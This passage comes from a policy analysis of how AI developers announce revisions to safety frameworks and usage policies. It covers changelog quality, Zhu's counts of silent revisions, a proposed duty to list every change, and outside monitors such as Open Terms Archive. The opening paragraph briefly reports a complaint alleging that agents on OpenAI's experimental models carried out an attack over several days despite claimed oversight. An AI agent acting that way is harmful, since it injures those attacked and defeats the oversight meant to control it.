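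In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that agents running on OpenAI's experimental models carried out the attack over about two and a half days in July. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test such models under constant oversight, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI's conduct didn't match its assurances, which he can do without comparing two versions of a framework.

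xAI's revision of June 2026 might be a better test of the duty to justify changes. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no account of any of them. If xAI's revenue was high enough and any of those changes was a material modification, the company owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu was still working on the study in September. That isn't proof of a violation, since xAI could argue that the new text explains itself or that none of the changes was material in the legal sense, and Zhu doesn't accuse it of breaking the law.

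## Do changelogs give readers enough notice?

A company could obey all these rules and still leave readers unable to tell which promises it had changed. Readers who relied on the old text need enough information, early enough, to stop relying on it.

### What adequate notice requires

Readers have to be able to find the notice. A changelog on the policy page works well because anyone who checks the policy will come across it. A post on another site is harder to find, unless the policy links to it.

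The notice should name each material change. If Larkfield wrote only "We have revised our rules on housing", the tenants' association would still have to compare the two versions, which a notice is supposed to make unnecessary. Listing only the most important changes isn't enough either, because different people rely on different commitments and the company seldom knows who relies on what.

A changelog should also make clear whether each commitment became stronger or weaker. Someone who reads that Microsoft was "adjusting" the schedule for discussing its framework may reasonably look no further. A weaker commitment often calls for a response, such as withdrawing advice or objecting to a manager, while a stronger one usually doesn't.

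The reasons for a change are less urgent than a list of what changed, since the tenants' association could correct its advice without knowing why Larkfield dropped the ban. But employees and regulators need the reasons to judge whether the company had a good excuse. Reasons can't replace the list, however. Anthropic defended version 3.0 of its framework at length and left out 27 material changes.

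Companies should give notice before a change takes effect, while people can still object, look for another supplier or turn down a job. This rule needs an exception for emergencies. If Larkfield discovers that customers are using its model to attack hospitals, it should be able to ban that use the same afternoon. But emergencies rarely force a company to loosen a safety promise overnight, so the exception should mostly cover new restrictions.

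The notice should reach the people who relied on the old text. A company can't find all of them, but it can use the channels it first used to publicise the commitment. Google's chief executive announced the weapons pledge on the company's blog, and its employees had demanded something like it, so a plain statement on the blog and an email to staff would have been the natural way to withdraw it. Larkfield has no list of tenants' groups, but it could let anybody subscribe to notices of changes.

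The old version of the document should stay online. Otherwise readers have to trust the company's description of its own edit, and they may never discover a mistake in the changelog.

### Four notices compared

The table below applies these tests to OpenAI's two changelog entries, Google's blog post and the redline Anthropic published for version 3.1 of its framework, taking into account the summaries and notes that accompanied each.

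| Test | OpenAI, January 2024 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Google, February 2025 | Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | Yes, on the policy page | Yes, on the policy page and in the help centre | Partly; on the main blog, in a post about an annual report | Yes, beside the new version |
| Names each material change | No | Partly; omits the new exemptions for partners, for example | No | Yes, all five |
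| Shows the direction | No | For new approval rules, but not for "clarified" ones | No | For three of the five |
| Gives reasons | Not for lifting the ban | Only in general terms | For the new principles, but not for the deletion | For some changes |
| Comes before the change | No, same day | Yes, by thirty days | No, same day | No, same day |
| Reaches people who relied on the old text | No sign of it | Partly; readers can sign up for updates | Partly; a note on the 2018 post links to the new page | No sign of it |
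| Keeps the old version available | No link in the entry | Yes, linked from the top of the policy | Yes, but nothing marks the pledge as withdrawn | Yes, every version |

The tests aren't equally important, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. Thirty days' warning is of little use to someone who can't tell from the notice that the rule they care about has changed.

OpenAI improved a great deal between its two entries, mostly in timing and access to the old text, and less in how it described the changes. It also summarised the 2026 revision in four bullet points in its help centre, three of which present the change as clarifying something or incorporating something that already existed.

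OpenAI could have given more detail in the 2024 entry. It explained another set of changes, due to take effect on 31 January 2024, in a question-and-answer page titled *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*. There, OpenAI described how the arbitration procedures had changed by naming both the old arbitration service and the new one. Customers could not learn from the 2024 entry that soldiers could now use ChatGPT.

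Google gave more reasons than OpenAI did in 2024, but only for the principles it was adopting. Readers had to learn elsewhere what it had dropped. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quoted the old line on surveillance and the wording that replaced it. Google's own post should have included something close to that comparison.

Anthropic's redline is the only one of the four notices that shows every material change, but the company's descriptions of the revision are slightly inconsistent. On its website, Anthropic mentioned "two minor updates" and some smaller edits for style and clarity. In the changelog inside the policy, it listed three points, called them mostly clarifications, and added that one involved "some substantive changes". Zhu coded four of the five material changes as weakening a commitment and the fifth as an addition.

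Anthropic also gave no advance warning. It promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can post the text the day it takes effect and still keep the promise. The policy commits Anthropic to keeping the current version on its website but doesn't require it to keep earlier ones there, although in practice it does. Anthropic's redline combined with OpenAI's thirty days' notice would pass most of the tests, and each company has already shown that its half is feasible.

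### Do longer or more itemised accounts work better?

Zhu compared the five safety framework revisions that had an itemised changelog with the three that a company explained in prose. On the strict measure, which counts vague mentions as omissions, the itemised changelogs omitted 153 of 250 material changes (61%) and the prose accounts omitted 99 of 142 (70%).

That difference could be chance. Zhu tried all 56 ways of labeling three of the eight revisions "prose", and 13% produced a gap at least as large as the real one. On the lenient measure, which counts only complete omissions, the two forms were almost level, at 29% and 32%.

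The length of an account and the number of separate items in it vary much more than its form:

| Revision | Form | Words | Items | Strict silent revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 6 | 48% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 11 | 56% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 12 | 57% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 7 | 67% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 14,274 | 3 | 67% |
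| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 2,139 | 3 | 71% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 863 | 3 | 75% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 6 | 86% |

The length of a company's account made little difference to its silent revision rate. Anthropic wrote about forty times as many words about version 3.0 as Google DeepMind wrote about version 3.1, and still had the higher rate. Zhu measured the relationship with a rank correlation, where −1 would mean that the longer account always had the lower rate and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The correlation was −0.24 for length and −0.58 for the number of items listed, so companies that listed more items tended to leave less out.

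Zhu concludes that granularity matters more than form, but the evidence is thin. With only eight revisions, a correlation as strong as −0.58 would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The correlation also largely reflects the difference between forms, because all three prose accounts had just three items. Among the five itemised changelogs alone, it is about −0.1. It also weakened to −0.13 when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes. A list can have many items that are too vague to help. Microsoft listed six items but clearly announced only three of its 21 changes.

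The better evidence comes from Anthropic's version 3.1, because readers could use either a redline or a written summary of the same revision. Zhu traced all 61 commitments and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's website entry and changelog together left two without a clear announcement. One concerned how Anthropic uses its employees' feedback on its risk reports. The changelog mentioned this topic but didn't describe the change. Neither summary mentioned the other change, which affected which models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether a risk report must cover it.

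The redline showed all five changes, as a redline does by design, but the summaries missed two. The omissions are more telling because the revision was small and the company publishes more about its revisions than most.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a legal "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Developers would still have a duty to give reasons, and they could defend a change at any length.

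Such a list can be short. Microsoft could have written "We will discuss the framework at least every twelve months instead of every six (weaker)." If the same duty covered usage policies, which Zhu doesn't propose, OpenAI could have replaced "clearer" in its January 2024 entry with two sentences: "Removed the ban on military and warfare uses. Added a ban on using weapons to the ban on developing them."

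Anthropic already writes some entries in nearly this form. In July 2026 it reported that it no longer had to share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff and would instead share them with at least 200 employees. Readers can see from this entry what changed and in which direction. The same list also reported a revised threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern", which gives a reason for the change but not its direction. The enumeration duty would require Anthropic to write the second entry as plainly as the first.

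Zhu says that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically". That seems too generous, because the proposal requires the direction of each change, and in Zhu's own test the redline didn't make the direction clear for two of the five changes. A reader could see that Anthropic had altered the rule on feedback, but not whether the new rule was stricter. The duty makes more sense if it requires a list, with a redline to check that the list is complete.

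A list of changes would also help auditors, who compare what a company does with what it has promised. An auditor who starts from the current text will treat every weakened promise as if it had always been that weak. A list would at least show them when the standard had changed. Zhu suggests that researchers who grade safety frameworks should state which version they graded and grade again after each revision.

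### What would it cost?

Writing the list would take little work. Nine of the twelve developers in Zhu's study had issued at most one new version of their framework, and a model could produce the first draft, as one did for Zhu's labels. Someone would have to check the draft, but the staff who negotiated the new wording should be able to do that faster than an outsider.

A more serious worry is that people will stop reading. Meg Marco of Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) writes that companies usually announce changes to privacy policies with pop-ups or emails, and that research shows most people never read them. A list of all 86 material changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 would have even fewer readers, and if Anthropic emailed it to every Claude user, people would learn to delete such emails.

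A full changelog can be useful even if few people read it. If one reporter, union representative or tenants' association reads it, they can tell others about the changes that matter to them. To avoid notice fatigue, a company could publish the complete list on its policy page and email customers only about the few changes likely to affect what they do.

Readers can also miss an important change in a complete record if it appears among trivial ones. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 has 15 marked passages. Six are purely editorial, including the new version number and date, and the other nine produce the five material changes. An interested reader could review them all in a few minutes. But in a comprehensive rewrite, almost every line would be marked, and the redline would be little more useful than the two versions side by side. Zhu warns that a company could comply in form alone by marking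 every edit and flagging none as material. A rule could prevent this by requiring a list of material changes to come first, with removed and weakened commitments at the top.

Companies and their critics will also disagree about which changes are material. Anthropic thought version 3.1 mostly clarified its policy, so if the company alone decided what to list, it might have listed little. The disagreement may be smaller in practice, since the models that checked Zhu's labels seldom disputed which changes were material. They mostly disputed whether a vague description counted as an announcement, and plain lists would remove most of that difficulty. The simplest rule for borderline cases would be to require the company to list the change, since a mistake would only add one unnecessary line.

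It is harder for a changelog to say whether a change made a commitment stronger or weaker. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 54 made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu counts these as weaker, but a company would no doubt prefer to call them stronger. It would be sensible to let the company use neither label and require it to describe both effects. Meta's rule for high-risk models, for example, used to forbid their release and now allows it, but only with strong evidence that the safeguards work. A company might also hesitate to write "weaker" in a document that a regulator could quote in court. Printing the old and new wording together would show most readers the direction of the change without requiring the company to call its own commitment weaker.

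The hardest drawback to avoid is that companies may make vaguer promises. A company that has to report every change to a specific rule can save itself trouble by writing a vague one. Companies already have reasons to do this. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, found several small shortfalls, and concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". It now says that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". Anthropic may be right that some of its early rules were poorly designed, but a duty to list every change would give every company another reason to be less specific.

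The duty would expose part of this problem, because replacing a specific rule with a vague one is itself a material change. If Larkfield replaced "We will test every model for six weeks" with "We will test every model appropriately", it would have to list the change as a weakening. But the duty would not help when a new company's first framework is vague. Only a minimum standard for what frameworks must contain could fix that, which a changelog rule cannot provide.

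### Outside monitors

Several organisations already record changes that companies don't announce. The best known in this field is the AI Policy Watchtower, a log kept by the watchdog group The Midas Project. It is the closest thing to a public changelog written by someone other than the companies. Zhu criticises it for recording cases without defining a measure or reporting how reliable its records are, so nobody can tell from it how often companies make such edits or how many it misses.

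Open Terms Archive uses software to save the terms of online services at regular intervals, so that anyone can compare versions. One of its collections covers 56 documents from 12 providers of generative AI, and Open Terms Archive has checked them twice a day since 11 November 2025. The collection can catch a deleted ban within hours, but it tracks the texts that apply in the European Union and could miss an edit that only affects Americans.

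Archiving a policy isn't enough, because somebody still has to notice which changes matter. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) is a volunteer's note for Open Terms Archive about OpenAI's revision of 10 January 2024. Bai describes three new lists of prohibitions and mentions rules on profanity in chatbot names and on romantic companions. The note presents the universal rules as having "integrated the preexisting restrictions", with rephrasing and added examples, but doesn't mention that OpenAI had removed the ban on military use. Bai had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so the omission shows how easily an honest summariser can miss a deletion in a long rewrite. This gives some support to the innocent explanation of OpenAI's own entry, although OpenAI's staff knew what they had changed and Bai had to work it out.

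Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (April 2026) examines how YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok announced policy changes in the United States, mostly in the last five months of 2025. It classifies each announcement by how early it came, which channel the company used, and whether users could refuse the change. Facebook gave ten weeks' notice, by press release, email and in-app message, that it would use people's conversations with AI to personalise what they saw, but it offered no way to opt out. YouTube removed colloidal silver, a supposed remedy, from a list of harmful substances without advance notice. LinkedIn didn't announce, even in its privacy policy, that it would train AI on American users' data.

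Seven of the study's 14 examples came with no advance notice, but the researchers chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of disclosure, so they don't show how often platforms fail to give notice. The researchers also classified one YouTube change as having at least thirty days' notice, although the dates they give are 15 days apart. Their finding that companies didn't match the disclosure channel to the importance of the change is more useful, because it suggests that AI companies aren't alone in giving erratic notice.

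Zhu measured whether companies identified their changes, but not how early they did so or whom they told. The Open Terms Archive study fills this gap by measuring the timing and channels of notice, but leaves for later research how notice relates to the content and significance of a change. A combined study could show whether companies that warn people early also tell them more.

The Internet Archive is less specialised than either project, and often more useful for old texts. Zhu got both of Meta's files labelled version 1.1 from the Archive, including the one Meta had replaced. Without those copies, it would have been hard to show that Meta had narrowed the framework's scope. But the Archive has a version only if its software or a user saved the page while that version was online. Sites that require visitors to request access are especially likely to be missing.

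Automatic comparison also produces false alarms. Zhu lists 16 differences in the nine files that companies replaced without a new version label. Only the two in Meta's file were material; the others include a corrected surname and a change of punctuation. A monitor that reported all 16 would be accurate, but its readers would soon stop paying attention.

A company can also change what it allows without editing a policy. To detect such changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested which subjects models refuse to discuss. Their system, AI Watchman, covers more than 400 social issues. They used it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's separate moderation tool, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in English and Chinese. They found evidence that it can detect policy changes the companies never announced.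 It can't prove what the new policy is, because a model may also refuse more often after retraining for some unrelated reason. It also wouldn't detect a change if OpenAI quietly exempted one military customer from a rule that still applied to everyone else.

### Could companies leave it to the monitors?

These projects sometimes make a company's own notice less important. If Larkfield's tenants' association has already read in a newspaper that the housing ban is gone, it doesn't need a letter from Larkfield. Monitors also make it more likely that someone will catch a quiet edit, which gives companies a reason to announce it themselves.

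But Larkfield can't know in advance who will hear the news, and most people don't know the monitors exist. Someone who trusts an old pledge has no reason to look for an archive of policy changes. Some monitors also charge for the details. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial monitor that tracks OpenAI's usage policy, shows its full comparison of old and new text only to subscribers, who pay at least $19 a month.

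The projects can also end at any time. An earlier collection, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, began as part of a research project at the French university Sciences Po, and volunteers took it over when the project finished. It covered 48 services, four times as many as the newer collection, until tracking stopped on 1 December 2025. Harvard's Transparency Hub, which the Applied Social Media Lab released in March 2026, has more than 20,000 documents from over 300 companies. But it collects terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, and the announcement doesn't mention safety frameworks or AI principles.

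The company is far better placed than any of these projects to tell readers about an edit. It knows which words it changed and why, and can tell people with almost no effort. The projects have to reconstruct the change by comparing published versions, and they can't supply the company's reasons. They also can't report an edit until the company has posted it, so they can give advance warning only if the company publishes the new text before it takes effect.
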